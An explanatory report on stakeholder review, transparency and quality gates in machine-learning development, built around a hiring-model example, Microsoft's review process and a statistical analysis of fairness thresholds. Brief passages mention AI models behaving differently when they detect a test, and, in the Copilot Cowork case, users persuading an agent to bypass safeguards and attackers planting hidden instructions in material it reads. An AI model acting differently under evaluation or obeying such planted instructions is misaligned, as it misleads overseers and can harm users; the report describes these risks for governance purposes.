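# Stakeholder review, transparency and quality gates as ways to build ethics into machine-learning development

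## What does it mean to build ethics into machine-learning development?

Machine learning is a way of making software in which developers supply examples and an algorithm finds a rule that fits them. The resulting model takes in facts about a case and produces a prediction or a score. Banks use such models to decide on loans, hospitals to flag patients, and employers to sort job applicants. When a model treats one group of people worse than another, the cause is often a choice somebody made months before release. Organisations have therefore tried to build ethics into development as required steps for project teams.

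Stakeholder review, algorithmic transparency and quality gates are three recurring practices for building ethics into machine-learning development. In stakeholder review, developers ask the people who build, buy, use or are affected by a system to examine it. Algorithmic transparency means disclosing how developers built the system, what it does and where it fails. A quality gate is a point in development that a system may pass only if it meets stated conditions or a named person approves. It is not at all clear that any of these practices makes a system more ethical, and much of the difficulty comes from how machine-learning projects run.

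### The pipeline, followed through one system

A company that receives more applications than its recruiters can read may want a model to pick out the people worth interviewing. Hiring moves from sourcing candidates to screening, interviewing and selection. In *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues (2019) identified 18 vendors of algorithmic assessments for the screening stage alone. The vendors sold questionnaires, games and automated analysis of video interviews.

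The development pipeline is the repeated sequence of framing a problem, gathering data, training, testing, releasing and monitoring a model. For the screening model, framing means deciding what to predict. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) defines this step as translating a real-world problem into a prediction task. The company wants "good" employees, but a model can only predict something that somebody has recorded. In an example from *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019), an employer who wants personable sales staff may settle for predicted sales figures. Sales figures are then a proxy measure, a number used in place of a property nobody can measure directly.

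Passi and Barocas give three reasons why this choice bears on fairness. Groups may differ on the chosen outcome, so selecting on it favours one of them. The outcome may be harder to predict for some groups from the available data, and the model then makes more errors about those groups. Or the records may be less accurate for some people, as when managers underrate women in annual reviews. This last problem is hard to detect because the test data contain the same skewed reviews, so the model looks accurate when it reproduces them.

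The choice of what a model should predict, known as its target, carries a great deal of ethical weight, but it can be made without anyone noticing that it is a decision. Raghavan and colleagues found that vendors generally left this choice to the client. *FairTargetSim* (2024), which presents a simulator for choosing targets, describes developers who take the target as given and managers who do not know what depends on it.

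Developers must also decide whose data to use. Eight of the 18 vendors built assessments from the client's past and current employees, which leaves out everyone the client turned away, and nobody knows how those people would have done. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) trains its models only on interviewed applicants, since only they have an observed result. It describes a common alternative, predicting the recruiter's decision to interview. That lets a vendor use every application on file, but it assumes that anyone the recruiter passed over had low potential. The textbook chapter *Responsible AI* recounts an example of the general problem, in which Amazon scrapped a hiring model trained on past résumés after discovering that it systematically penalised women.

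Collecting more data does not always fix a model that works worse for one group. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, imagine an engineer whose smile detector misses women's smiles more often than men's. She gathers more pictures of women and the detector improves. Her colleague has a model, trained on human ratings of job candidates, that rarely recommends women. He also gathers more data on women, but nothing changes because the problem is in the ratings, and he has only collected more of them. A reviewer who saw only the gap between men and women in each model's results could not have told the engineers which remedy to try.

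Testing a résumé-screening model raises the question of which errors matter. The model scores each applicant, and someone has to choose the cut-off. A high cut-off saves recruiters' time but rejects more people who would have done the job well, while a low one leads to more interviews with unsuitable applicants. These errors harm different parties. *Don't let Ricci v. DeStefano Hold You Back* (2022) lists unequal error rates among the ways in which résumé screening becomes biased. A quality gate can set a numerical limit on the inequality, but only after someone has decided which error to count.

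Developers also decide where to release a model. Suresh and Guttag distinguish the population on which developers build and test a model from the population on which clients use it, and the two may not match. A hiring model that works for sales staff in one city may fail for warehouse staff in another. Recruiters may also use the model in ways nobody tested, such as automatically rejecting applicants with low scores when the developers meant the score as one consideration among several. However recruiters use the score, the people they hire become data for the next round of development.

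### Why an approval does not last

Passi and Barocas show that machine-learning projects rarely have a settled plan for a reviewer to examine. One of them spent six months as a data scientist at a large American company with a subsidiary, which they call CarCorp, that sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted a car loan. CarCorp wanted to improve the "quality" of these leads. The team first defined a good lead as someone a particular dealer would finance. Too few dealers shared their lending decisions, so the team turned to credit scores, which it had for only about a tenth of its leads and only as ranges. People at the company believed that dealers lent to people with scores above 500, so the team ended up trying to predict whether a person's score was over 500 instead of which dealer would lend to them. Even these predictions were barely more accurate than a coin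 flip, and the company halted the project.

Matching borrowers to lenders raises different ethical questions from sorting poor borrowers by credit score. If an ethics reviewer had approved the original plan, that approval would have covered a project the team then abandoned, even though nobody had acted in bad faith.

Models also change while the goal stays the same. Engineers have a rule for this, "Changing Anything Changes Everything". *Software Engineering Challenges of Deep Learning* (2018) explains that these systems entangle their inputs and settings, so an adjustment in one place can alter predictions elsewhere. Retraining adds a feedback loop like the one *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) describes in ranking systems, where a model's outputs shape its later training data. If the screening model turns away people with career breaks,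 the company hires few of them, and the next version has almost no examples of such people succeeding.

The results of testing one version of a model may not hold for the next. For *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) asked four commercial language models in September 2025 whether to invest in a start-up, and how much, varying only the founder's gender, origin and university. A year later, three of the four could not be re-tested in the same way, because providers had retired two and the third was no longer available through the same access route. The fourth was still available under the same name and, given identical prompts, showed a different overall pattern of bias, although no single effect had changed enough to pass the study's strictest test. The notice that providers promised for such changes ranged from none to six months.

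In the same study, every model, old or new, favoured founders from elite universities, though the size of the preference varied. An employer may therefore still learn from an old audit what kind of bias to look for, but not how large that bias is now.

A company that trains its own screening model at least knows when it has changed and can compare the versions, but the comparison can mislead. Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, cite clinical research in which updates could narrow, widen or leave unchanged the performance gaps between groups, and ask whether an audit would detect the change. In one of their examples, adapted here to hiring, the old model shortlists 50% of qualified applicants in both groups, and the new one shortlists 50% in one group and 55% in the other. The gap has grown by 5 percentage points. But the audit measures the size of the gap and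 ignores its direction, so chance errors either way count as disparity. With samples of 2,000 and 500 people, these errors make the old model appear to have a gap of about 2 points on average, and the audit therefore reports an average increase of only about 3 points. Averaging over more periods with samples of the same size doesn't remove that error, and it makes the wrong figure look more precise.

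Audits can even be wrong about the direction of a change in disparity. In one simulated setting with 2,000 audits, Ceross and Zhu changed only how they calculated the margin of uncertainty. Correct firm conclusions rose from 78 to 376, but wrong ones also rose, from 3 to 43. Of those 43, 13 reported a reduction in disparity that had not happened.

Freezing the model does not solve the problem either. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026) examines an earlier proposal that in effect forbids the owner to change predictions on the audited cases. It objects that this keeps the model essentially the same, ruling out any meaningful update.

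### What the three practices are for

Stakeholder review means asking stakeholders to examine a planned or existing system and recording what developers did with their answers. A stakeholder is anyone who builds, buys, uses or is affected by the system, including people who never touch it, such as the applicants whom the screening model assesses. The review is meant to supply knowledge that the team lacks. For example, an applicant with a stammer could point out early how automated speech scoring would affect her. More ambitious forms also aim to give such people a say. The record matters as much as the asking, because without it nobody can tell whether developers weighed and rejected the advice or never read it.

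Algorithmic transparency means disclosing, inside or outside the organisation, how developers built a system, what it does and where it fails. It differs from explainability, which concerns how a model arrives at its outputs. A vendor could publish every source of its training data and still be unable to tell an applicant why the model rejected her. Developers commonly use datasheets to describe datasets, and model cards to describe a model's intended uses, test results and limits. The *ABOUT ML Reference Document* from Partnership on AI, a coalition that includes several large technology companies, treats documentation as both a product that gives readers facts for judging the system and a process that makes the writers consider questions they might have skipped. It also concedes that transparency alone does not ensure good outcomes and can do harm, as when someone publishes the patient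 images used to develop a medical model.

A quality gate adds the power to stop a release. For example, the company might not release its screening model until someone has compared shortlisting rates for men and women and the head of recruitment has signed off. The gate depends on a blocking check, which is a test or review whose failure stops the release. If the check isn't blocking, a team can run the same test, record a bad result and release the model anyway.

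### Where the practices came from

Stakeholder review draws most on value sensitive design, an approach that Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn developed at the University of Washington from around 1990. Designers using this approach conduct conceptual, empirical and technical investigations to account for the values of people who use a technology and of those it affects indirectly. Mittelstadt (2019) observes in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* that such methods bring values and people into the process, but that it is hard to show how far the finished product reflects them. This difficulty raises a wider doubt about whether a process can establish that a system is ethical at all.

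The practice of requiring a committee's approval before work begins came from medicine. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 was a response to Nazi experiments on prisoners. In the United States, the National Research Act of 1974 and the Belmont Report of 1978 followed abuses such as the Tuskegee syphilis study, and review by research ethics boards became routine for studies on people. In 2012, the Menlo Report applied the Belmont principles to computing research.

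Quality gates come from engineering. Since the 1940s, engineers have split large chemical and mechanical projects into phases and decided between phases whether to continue. At NASA, an independent team assesses the design, and its review serves to authorise the release of money. Ethics boards and design reviews both assume that the protocol or design will not change after approval, an assumption that fits machine learning badly.

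In the late 2010s, though, most organisations took the easier step of publishing principles. Mittelstadt counts at least 84 such initiatives. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, found that the principles converged on transparency, fairness, avoidance of harm, responsibility and privacy, but differed on what these words meant and how to implement them. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2019) compared 21 guidelines and found technical explanations in only two, both of which offered very little. *Time for AI (Ethics) Maturity Model Is Now* (2021) reports a survey which found that guidelines had not notably affected industry practice.

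If Mittelstadt is right, more detail would not have been enough. People hold different but reasonable conceptions of fairness, and agreement on the word hides their disagreement until someone has to build a system. Everyone at the hiring company can endorse "fair hiring" and still disagree about whether it requires equal shortlisting rates or equal error rates. Agreement on the principle does not justify either requirement, so each needs its own defence. Medicine faces similar disputes, but it has a shared aim, long-tested institutions for working through them and the power to take away a doctor's licence. Software developers had none of these. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) nevertheless proposed that internal auditors check each system against the organisation's declared principles before deployment.

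### Four kinds of evidence

Suppose the hiring company now announces that it has consulted applicants, written a model card and set up a gate. Four different things might back up the claim that this did some good:

- The practice took place. There are minutes of the consultation, and the model card exists.
- It changed a decision. The team dropped manager ratings as its target after hearing from applicants.
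- It changed the system. The new model ranks people differently from the one the team would otherwise have released.
- It changed what happened to people. Qualified applicants who would have lost out got interviews, or jobs.

Each step can fail even when the one before it succeeds. Hagendorff reports a controlled study in which 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers responded to eleven ethical scenarios. Only some were shown the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional body, and their answers showed no statistically significant difference from the others' on any scenario. Scenarios are a limited substitute for real work, and a code is a weaker instrument than a gate, but the result is a clear example of a practice being carried out without changing decisions. Enforcement seems to matter a good deal. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis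 in which simply having a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour, but codes that organisations embedded in their culture and actively enforced did have an effect.

Changing a decision may not change the system. Suresh and Guttag's second engineer decided to act and collected more records of women, but his model behaved as before.

The step from the system to its effect on people is the easiest to overlook. Recruiters stand between the model and the applicant, and interviews and final selection still follow, so a fairer shortlist can lead to the same hires. A measure of fairness can also improve without helping the people it was meant to help. Facchini describes an experiment by Botelho and Wang in which language models avoided ranking women and minority founders last without making them more likely to win. Ceross and Zhu point out that a gap between groups can close because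 the model got worse for the group it had served better, which improves the fairness figure but leaves nobody better off.

Evidence that a practice took place is also by far the easiest to produce, which is a reason to expect a lot of it. Raghavan and colleagues found at least an abstract mention of bias on the websites of 15 of the 18 vendors, and explicit discussion of compliance or adverse impact on 7. Most sites did not make clear whether the vendor had validated its models at all, though vendors may do more than they advertise. Evidence of how a practice affected people is much harder to produce. It requires knowing what happened to the applicants and what would have happened to them without the practice, since hiring can also change because the labour market did. The company's own files are not enough, because they don't record what happened to applicants after they were rejected.

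## Where does ethical review fit in a project that keeps changing?

Approvals go out of date as systems change, so a company has to decide when to review them again. Reviewing every change would overwhelm the reviewers with mostly small ones, while reviewing once a year would miss a great deal. Companies usually compromise by sorting projects by risk, reviewing the riskier ones early and again before release, and listing the events that reopen an approval.

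### How a company schedules its reviews

Microsoft (2022) published such a schedule in the second version of its Responsible AI Standard, a set of requirements for the company's product teams. Microsoft has since redesigned the Standard, but the 2022 text shows how the parts fit together.

Microsoft's process starts with an impact assessment, a structured document on whom a system could harm, how, and what the team will do about it. The team writes it early, typically while still deciding what the product is for. The assessment also sorts projects by risk. The team must report any Sensitive Use to a central Office of Responsible AI, and the company limits the development or deployment of Restricted Uses. In Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), Sensitive Uses include systems that could affect people's life opportunities, physical safety or human rights.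 A model that screens job applicants would presumably count.

Risk also determines who tests a product. For high-risk products, Microsoft uses a central "red team", which works independently of the product teams and attacks a system to find its failures. For other products, the developers generally attack their own work, and the company reviews the results before launch. A team that underrates its project's risk can therefore avoid both independent testing and extra paperwork.

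Under the 2022 Standard, the team needs approval from designated reviewers before development starts. It returns to them if a near-final version misses the release criteria the team set in advance. For goals such as human oversight, the team and the reviewers then agree on a plan for managing the gap until the team can close it, so a missed criterion doesn't automatically stop the release.

The team must update the assessment and take it back to the reviewers at least once a year, whenever it adds an intended use, and before moving to a new release stage, such as from a private trial to a public one. Microsoft's template for the assessment has separate boxes for where the system runs now, where the next release will run, and where later ones might.

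Retraining is not on that list. If the hiring company from the earlier example retrained its screening model on this year's recruits and kept using it for the same purpose, the new model could run for most of a year before anyone reopened the assessment. The Standard partly addresses this by requiring teams to decide how often to repeat their tests, but repeating a test doesn't involve the reviewers again. The car-loan project that Passi and Barocas observed might also have gone without a new review when the team changed what it was predicting, because the intended use, finding better sales leads, stayed the same. Reviewers would then have seen the change at the next release stage, after the team had done the work.

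### An internal audit before launch

Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues proposed a more thorough examination in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*. A dedicated team of auditors inside the company would follow the product through five stages, each of which produces documents. Eight of the nine authors worked at Google, but the paper proposes a method rather than describing Google's own procedure.

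| Stage | What the auditors do | Main documents |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Ask what the system is for and whom it may affect | Ethical review of the use; social impact assessment |
| Mapping | Find out who builds the system and how, partly through interviews | Stakeholder map; field study; first list of possible failures |
| Artifact collection | Check that the product team has produced its paperwork, and fill gaps | Audit checklist; datasheets; model cards |
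| Testing | Try to make the system fail in the ways already listed | Test results; chart ranking risks by likelihood and severity |
| Reflection | Compare the results with the company's principles | Plan for reducing risks; design history file; summary report |

The list of possible failures comes from safety engineering, where analysts work through the ways a design could go wrong before anyone builds it. Raji and colleagues apply the method to two imaginary products. The first is a photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile. At the mapping stage, the auditors notice that it may exclude some autistic people and people from cultures with different habits of smiling. The datasheet shows that about 78% of the faces in the training data belong to people aged 45 or under, and the model performs worse in tests on some under-represented groups. The company could retrain the model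 on more varied faces, let customers choose whether to switch the feature on, and go ahead. The second product screens reports of child abuse. A missed case could leave a child in danger and a false alarm could break up a family, so the same audit might lead the company to cancel the project.

For a project that keeps changing, the design history file is probably the most useful of these documents. Later reviewers can use it to reconstruct the main decisions and check whether a proposed change undoes an earlier safeguard. But the audit happens only once, before launch. Raji and colleagues recommend further adversarial testing of released products, but they don't list events that would reopen the whole audit. They also don't say how a company should choose which systems to audit. That choice matters because they expect the work to be "boring, slow, meticulous and methodical", and no company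 will do that for every system. The auditors also work for the same company as the people they audit, which Raji and colleagues acknowledge makes independence hard.

### Repeating the questions as the panel changes

*Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2021) deals with change more directly. Lavin and colleagues adapted NASA's scale for tracking a technology's maturity. Their version has ten levels, from a research idea at Level 0 to a system in use at Level 9. Each level ends with a gated review, in which a panel either promotes the technology or gives the team a list of unfinished tasks.

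The panel changes as the project advances. The head of the research team reviews Level 0 alone, and other researchers review Level 1. Engineers join at Level 3. At Level 4 the team tries the technology on real data for a real application, and in many organisations product managers see the technology for the first time. By Level 8 the panel represents all the stakeholders. Every panel works through the organisation's ethics checklist, including questions that earlier panels have already answered.

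Repeating a checklist would achieve little if the same people filled it in each time. New members may know things the others don't. In the hiring example, a researcher might see nothing wrong with training a model on managers' ratings, while a recruiter who joined at Level 4 might know that some of those managers marked women down.

Teams record assumptions and known weaknesses on a TRL ("technology readiness level") Card, which passes from one panel to the next. The sample card for a system that examines brain tissue includes warnings that a human expert must remain involved and that nobody has validated the system for other diseases. Teams also score the risk of each requirement by multiplying the probability of failure by the component's importance, rated from 1 to 10. A requirement with a 20% chance of failure and an importance of 8 scores 1.6, so it ranks ahead of one with a 5% chance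 and an importance of 10, which scores 0.5, but risks that nobody has written down are left out of the ranking.

The framework also has rules for returning a component to an earlier level, a move Lavin and colleagues call a switchback. The component must then pass the later reviews again. Any change to a component of a system in use sends that component back to Level 7 or earlier. At Level 7, engineers test successive versions against the same fixed set of data, and the panel pays particular attention to ethics. A retrained hiring model would have to pass these tests and reviews before replacing the old one. This requirement closes the gap in Microsoft's 2022 list, but it would mean weekly reviews for a company that retrains its model every week.

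Lavin and colleagues support the framework with accounts of projects that used it. In one project, a system for spotting meteors in night-sky video, they credit the mixed panel at Level 4 with helping to identify problems with unbalanced data that the team would probably have overlooked. This is plausible, but they did not compare the team with a similar one that worked without the framework. The accounts also contain far more about data and engineering than about findings from the ethics checklist.

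### Ethical questions in short work cycles

Many software teams plan their work in "sprints", cycles of a few weeks at most, and decide what to do next at the end of each one. A formal review panel is hard to fit into this schedule. *ECCOLA* (2020) introduced a method that uses a deck of cards to bring ethical questions into the sprint.

*A Deployment Model to Extend Ethically Aligned AI Implementation Method ECCOLA* (2021) describes 21 cards under eight themes, including data, transparency, fairness and accountability. At the start of a sprint, the team picks the cards relevant to the coming work and records why. During the sprint, it returns to those cards and notes what it has done about each. At the end, it evaluates those actions and chooses cards for the next sprint. If the hiring company planned to add video interviews, for example, its team might pick the card on data quality and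 ask whether the recordings included people with different accents.

Teams can also use the cards to write "user stories", short statements of what somebody needs from the software. One for the hiring system might read, "As an applicant who stammers, I can ask for a written assessment." *Implementation of Ethically Aligned Design with Ethical User stories in SMART terminal* (2021) used ECCOLA to turn notes from a project workshop into user stories for a passenger terminal. Microsoft's *RAI plan template* is similarly meant to turn the findings of an assessment into items on the team's list of work. The team still has to weigh an ethical concern on that list against every other task, but will at least see it when planning the next sprint.

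Because teams return to ECCOLA's questions in every sprint, the method can keep up with a changing project better than an annual review can. Its weakness is that the team chooses its own cards and judges its own answers. Developers who don't see a fairness problem have no reason to pick the fairness card, and no step requires an outsider's approval. Evidence for the method was also limited in 2021, when *Governance of Ethical and Trustworthy AI Systems* noted that nobody had analysed it beyond its own development and validation. ECCOLA may help a team notice problems, but a company that wants the power to stop a release still needs a separate gate.

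### Microsoft's process in 2026

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) describes the redesigned Standard, which now separates models, the platforms on which customers build with them, and finished applications. It has one chapter for technology Microsoft develops and another for outside applications it deploys. Core requirements always apply, and "scenario" requirements are added for particular cases, such as AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps using other software. This division should let the company rewrite its rules for agents without revising the whole Standard.

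Sorting projects is now partly automatic: employees answer a few factual questions, and software directs them to the requirements for their project, with quality control to catch mistakes. This makes the process easier for employees who know their product but can't judge its risks. A project goes to Sensitive Use review if its foreseeable use or misuse could seriously affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights.

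From July 2025 to June 2026, Microsoft carried out more than 450 Sensitive Use reviews and nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features. The generative AI reviews averaged about ten per working day. The Sensitive Uses team has handled just over 1,900 submissions since 2019, nearly a quarter of them in that one year. More than 30% of the year's Sensitive Use cases involved agents or similar autonomous features, and nearly 30% were systems built for particular customers. These figures show that Microsoft reviews many projects, but they don't include the number of releases that reviewers changed or refused.

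Microsoft describes one of these cases, Copilot Cowork, in some detail. The agent went to Sensitive Use review because it can act in a user's Microsoft 365 account, such as by sending emails and scheduling meetings. The Sensitive Uses team and the red team identified the main risks, which included users persuading the agent to bypass its safeguards and attackers hiding instructions in material it reads. The developers then ran tests designed for those risks. Microsoft reports "a higher degree of resistance", but the published case includes no scores or baseline for comparison.

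Several safeguards followed. Cowork asks for the user's approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user gave permission in the original instructions. It can't reach files the user can't open, and it won't evaluate individual employees' performance. Microsoft released it to an early-access programme in late March 2026 and to customers generally in June. In between, the company collected feedback and checked that the safeguards worked.

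The case follows the schedule, with sorting, identified risks, tests, safeguards and a staged release. But it omits when the review began, who approved the release and whether the reviewers asked for anything the developers hadn't already planned. An outsider therefore can't tell whether the permission step came from the review or was part of the original design.

Microsoft's process leaves more of the testing to the developers than the audit that Raji and colleagues proposed in 2020 does. In that audit, the auditors run the tests and write the final report, whereas Cowork's own team ran the tests designed for it. But Microsoft has a way to decide which projects deserve close attention, and a route back into review after release. In 2025 its security response centre received over 11,000 submissions about possible problems, and more than 600 became full AI safety or security cases. Microsoft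 argues in *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) that assessing systems before deployment is no longer enough, because an agent's risks can change as it deals with users and other software.

### Early review or late review

Early in a project, reviewers can still change what a system is for, but they have little to examine. Later they can test the real system, but by then the company has paid for the data, written the code and perhaps promised customers a release date.

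Lavin and colleagues emphasise several points between these extremes. They want every organisation to discuss ethics at Level 4, when the team knows what the model can do and what data it uses. They return to the subject at Level 6, when the real use is clearer. They particularly stress it at Level 7, because the team now has tests to work with and can deal with problems better than it could just before shipping. They also give an engineering example of how early review helps. A physics project had to work with a million-line simulator that was impractical to rewrite. The team found this out early and designed around it, and Lavin and colleagues think the problem might have been insurmountable if discovered late.

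The best time for a review depends on what the reviewers want to know. They can ask whether managers' ratings are a fair thing to predict before the model is finished, and the answer becomes harder to act on once the company has built everything around those ratings. They can measure error rates only after a model exists, but some remedies, such as moving the cut-off score, stay easy until quite late. It may only become clear after a limited release whether recruiters will treat a score as advice or as a verdict. Any single review will therefore come at the wrong time for some of these questions.

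The child-abuse example shows how easily auditors can identify a risk early but act on it late. They can see at the scoping stage that mistakes could lead to a child's death or break up a family, but the possibility of cancelling the project comes up only in the last stage, when the company already has a model to test. Deciding earlier would have saved the company money and probably been easier. The car-loan project showed that early approval alone isn't enough either. Spreading reviews across the project therefore seems sensible, but the case for it rests on reasoning and on developers' accounts of their own work. A trial that varied the timing of review would provide much better evidence.

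### When AI agents do the development work

AI agents now write much of the code and also produce tests and documents. Microsoft cites internal studies from the early years of generative AI in which developers using its GitHub Copilot assistant finished certain coding tasks 55% faster. Copilot's newer agent version can analyse a whole codebase, edit many files, run tests and propose fixes.

When reviews follow the calendar, faster development means that each one covers a smaller share of the versions released. A team that releases ten versions a year and holds one annual review examines one version in ten. If agents let the team release 200, the same review covers one in 200. Rules that tie reviews to events, like those of Lavin and colleagues, avoid this problem, but the reviewers then have twenty times as much work.

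Microsoft's account of its own engineers' use of GitHub Copilot is mostly about ordinary code review. People may approve the agent's suggestions, look only at high-risk changes, or rely on automated checks that pass problems to a human. Engineers still review changes before they enter the product, security software scans the code, and the company limits which AI models they may use on sensitive code. These checks are good at finding bugs and security holes but poorly suited to detecting that an agent has trained a hiring model on managers' ratings instead of sales figures, since the code may run perfectly and pass every test. Microsoft gives no figures on what its reviewers miss or whether they are keeping up.

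Automation can also help the reviewers. Microsoft has released ASSERT, which turns written descriptions of how a system should behave into tests, and RAMPART, which turns the red team's discoveries into tests that developers can repeat whenever the system changes. But much automated testing relies on one AI model to grade another's output. Microsoft's own researchers found problems with the validity of this method and warned that common approaches can lead to unreliable conclusions about safety. They also found that some models behave differently when they detect a test. A company could therefore run far more tests and still be wrong about how its system behaves in use.

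Agents can also draft impact assessments, which makes writing one a less reliable way to get a team to think. Microsoft's researchers found that people who used AI for knowledge work reported less critical thinking. The study relied on workers' own impressions and did not look at impact assessments, but a reviewer who receives a well-written form can no longer assume that the team thought through the answers.

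## How does a quality gate turn an ethical requirement into a pass or a fail?

Quality gates are attractive largely because they test the system itself, so good writing is less help in passing one than in passing an impact assessment. But a test can't check a requirement like "the system must be fair" until somebody turns it into a number with a limit. Whether the system passes depends heavily on the measure and limit they choose.

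### From a principle to a blocked release

Suppose the hiring company's principle is that its screening model should treat men and women fairly. The team measures fairness by dividing the women's shortlisting rate by the men's. It takes 200 men and 200 women from last year's applicants as test data and decides that a model scoring below a threshold of 0.80 will not go live. A computer can run this blocking check in seconds.

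The company could have made each of these choices differently. The shortlisting ratio does not show whether the model picked the right women. Most people's idea of fairness is probably closer to comparing the share of qualified women the model rejects with the share of qualified men it rejects. But the company can't make that comparison, because it never learns which rejected applicants were qualified. The shortlisting ratio needs only a count of the people on the shortlist, which may explain much of its appeal.

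The threshold is just as open to dispute. A limit of 0.80 lets the company shortlist women at four-fifths of the rate for men, but the word "fairly" doesn't imply that number. Last year's applicants may also differ from next year's, especially if the company has started advertising somewhere new.

The company also has to decide what happens when a model fails the gate. It can block the release, send the model back for retraining, or let a manager grant an exception. Exceptions will often be loopholes, but a strict block can keep a worse model in use. This happens if the new model fails with a score of 0.78 while the current one scores 0.65.

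In an automated gate, software calculates the measure, compares it with the limit and stops the release if the result fails. In other gates, a person or panel looks at the evidence and decides. An automated gate can check every retrained version, which suits a project that changes weekly, but it cannot detect a bad rule. A person might, and can also consider matters that nobody has measured, such as whether the company should be scoring applicants' speech at all. But people are slow, and they can override a warning, as OpenAI did in 2025 when it released a GPT-4o update even though some expert testers had thought it felt slightly off.

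It might be sensible to automate the checks that every new version needs and have people review any change to the target, the data source or the use. The company must also decide who may edit the automated rule, since anyone who can lower the threshold from 0.80 to 0.75 can let a failing version pass.

### An automated fairness gate for heart disease models

Hossain, Khan and colleagues (2026) built an automated gate for models that predict heart disease, which they describe in *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines*. (MLOps, or machine learning operations, is the engineering work of releasing and maintaining models.) They argue that existing fairness toolkits mostly produce reports for people to read, whereas their pipeline blocks the release of a model that fails.

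The gate uses two measures, both comparing men with women. Demographic parity difference is the gap between the shares of men and women whom the model flags as having heart disease. The equalised odds measure is the larger of two gaps between the sexes, one in the share of sick patients flagged and the other in the share of healthy patients flagged. The pipeline blocks a model if either measure exceeds 0.05, or 5 percentage points, on data held back from training. After release, it retrains the model if the incoming data drift too far from the original data.

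Hossain and colleagues used three public datasets. On the Cleveland dataset, with 303 patients, the original model had an accuracy of 88% and a demographic parity difference of 0.31, far over the limit. They retrained it with extra weight on patients whose sex was uncommon among people with the same diagnosis. The retrained model passed, with a demographic parity difference of 0.04, an equalised odds measure of 0.03 (up from 0.00) and an accuracy of 86%. On a dataset of 70,000 patients, all three types of model they tried passed without correction. For the third dataset, Statlog, with 270 patients, they report accuracy and similar measures but no fairness results.

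The check took 41 seconds, estimated at less than 5% of typical training time, so a team could run it on every new version.

It is less clear whether the verdicts mean much. The pipeline holds back a fifth of each dataset for the gate, or about 61 patients for Cleveland. Even if half of them were women, one patient would change the women's rate by more than 3 percentage points, and the margin of error on the gap between the sexes would be roughly 25 points either way. That sample is far too small for a 5-point limit. In the large dataset the margin would be under 2 points, but the gate had nothing to block there because every model passed.

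The monitoring results are also puzzling. The paper reports that no alert was triggered when the system in "production" had a demographic parity difference of 0.07, which is over the gate's limit. (Its abstract gives a figure of 0.05 or less.) Perhaps the alert used a looser limit than the gate. If so, a real company could easily make the same mistake, and a strict gate would not help much.

Hossain and colleagues assessed fairness mainly by sex, and they acknowledge that the thresholds were practical choices. They simulated the 30-day monitoring period. Ten doctors rated the explanations of the predictions, but the study did not measure whether patients received better care. It shows that engineers can build a fairness check that stops a release. It did not test whether a company would leave the check on when it blocked a product managers wanted to launch.

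### How often chance decides the result

The hiring company's limit of 0.80 comes from the four-fifths rule, part of US employment guidelines dating from 1978. Under the rule, a selection rate below four-fifths of the rate for the most successful group generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a hiring practice puts a group at a disadvantage, whether or not anyone intended it. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces the law on job discrimination, has approved the rule's withdrawal, according to SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026). TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* reports that the vote was 2–1, on 8 December 2026, and explains that employers can still be liable for disparate impact. Employers will therefore still need a way to measure it, and any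 threshold they choose will have the same statistical problems.

In the company's test, the model shortlists 60 of the 200 men (30%) and 48 of the 200 women (24%). The ratio of the two rates is 24/30 = 0.80, so the model just passes. If it had shortlisted one fewer woman, the ratio would have been 0.78 and the model would have failed.

Those 400 people are only a sample, and another 400 would have given somewhat different counts. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty: the method behind it produces ranges that contain the true ratio in about 95% of repeated samples. For a ratio of two rates, the calculation uses logarithms. The standard error, a measure of how much the logarithm of the ratio would vary between samples, is

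√(1/48 − 1/200 + 1/60 − 1/200) = 0.166

Multiplying this by 1.96 and converting back from logarithms gives a factor of 1.384. Dividing 0.80 by that factor gives 0.58, and multiplying 0.80 by it gives 1.11. The company's result is therefore compatible both with a model that shortlists women at little more than half the rate for men and with one that slightly favours women.

Now suppose that in the long run the model would shortlist 30% of men and 21% of women. Its true ratio is 0.70 and it ought to fail. In a sample of this size, the company should expect 60 men and 42 women on the shortlist. To pass, the model needs at least 0.8 × 60 = 48 women, or six more than expected. Both counts vary by chance, however, and the standard deviation of the number of women minus 0.8 times the number of men is

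√(200 × 0.21 × 0.79 + 0.8² × 200 × 0.30 × 0.70) = 7.75

Six is only 0.77 of a standard deviation, and luck supplies at least that much about 22% of the time.

A team that fails will naturally change something and try again. If the changes achieve nothing, every new version has the same true rates of 30% and 21%. If the team tests five such versions, each on fresh applicants, the chance that all five fail is 0.78⁵, or about 0.29, so at least one passes about 71% of the time. The team can get this pass without cheating, simply by stopping at the first version that passes. In the pipeline that Hossain and colleagues built, failing the fairness check automatically starts retraining, and they mention no limit on the number of attempts.

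Repeating the calculation for other sample sizes shows that larger samples help a great deal. The last column is for a model that truly shortlists 30% of both groups.

| Applicants tested per group | Model with true ratio 0.70 passes one test | It passes at least one of five tests | Model with equal rates fails one test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 22% | 71% | 7% |
| 1,000 | 4% | 20% | under 0.1% |
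| 2,000 | 0.7% | 4% | under 0.1% |

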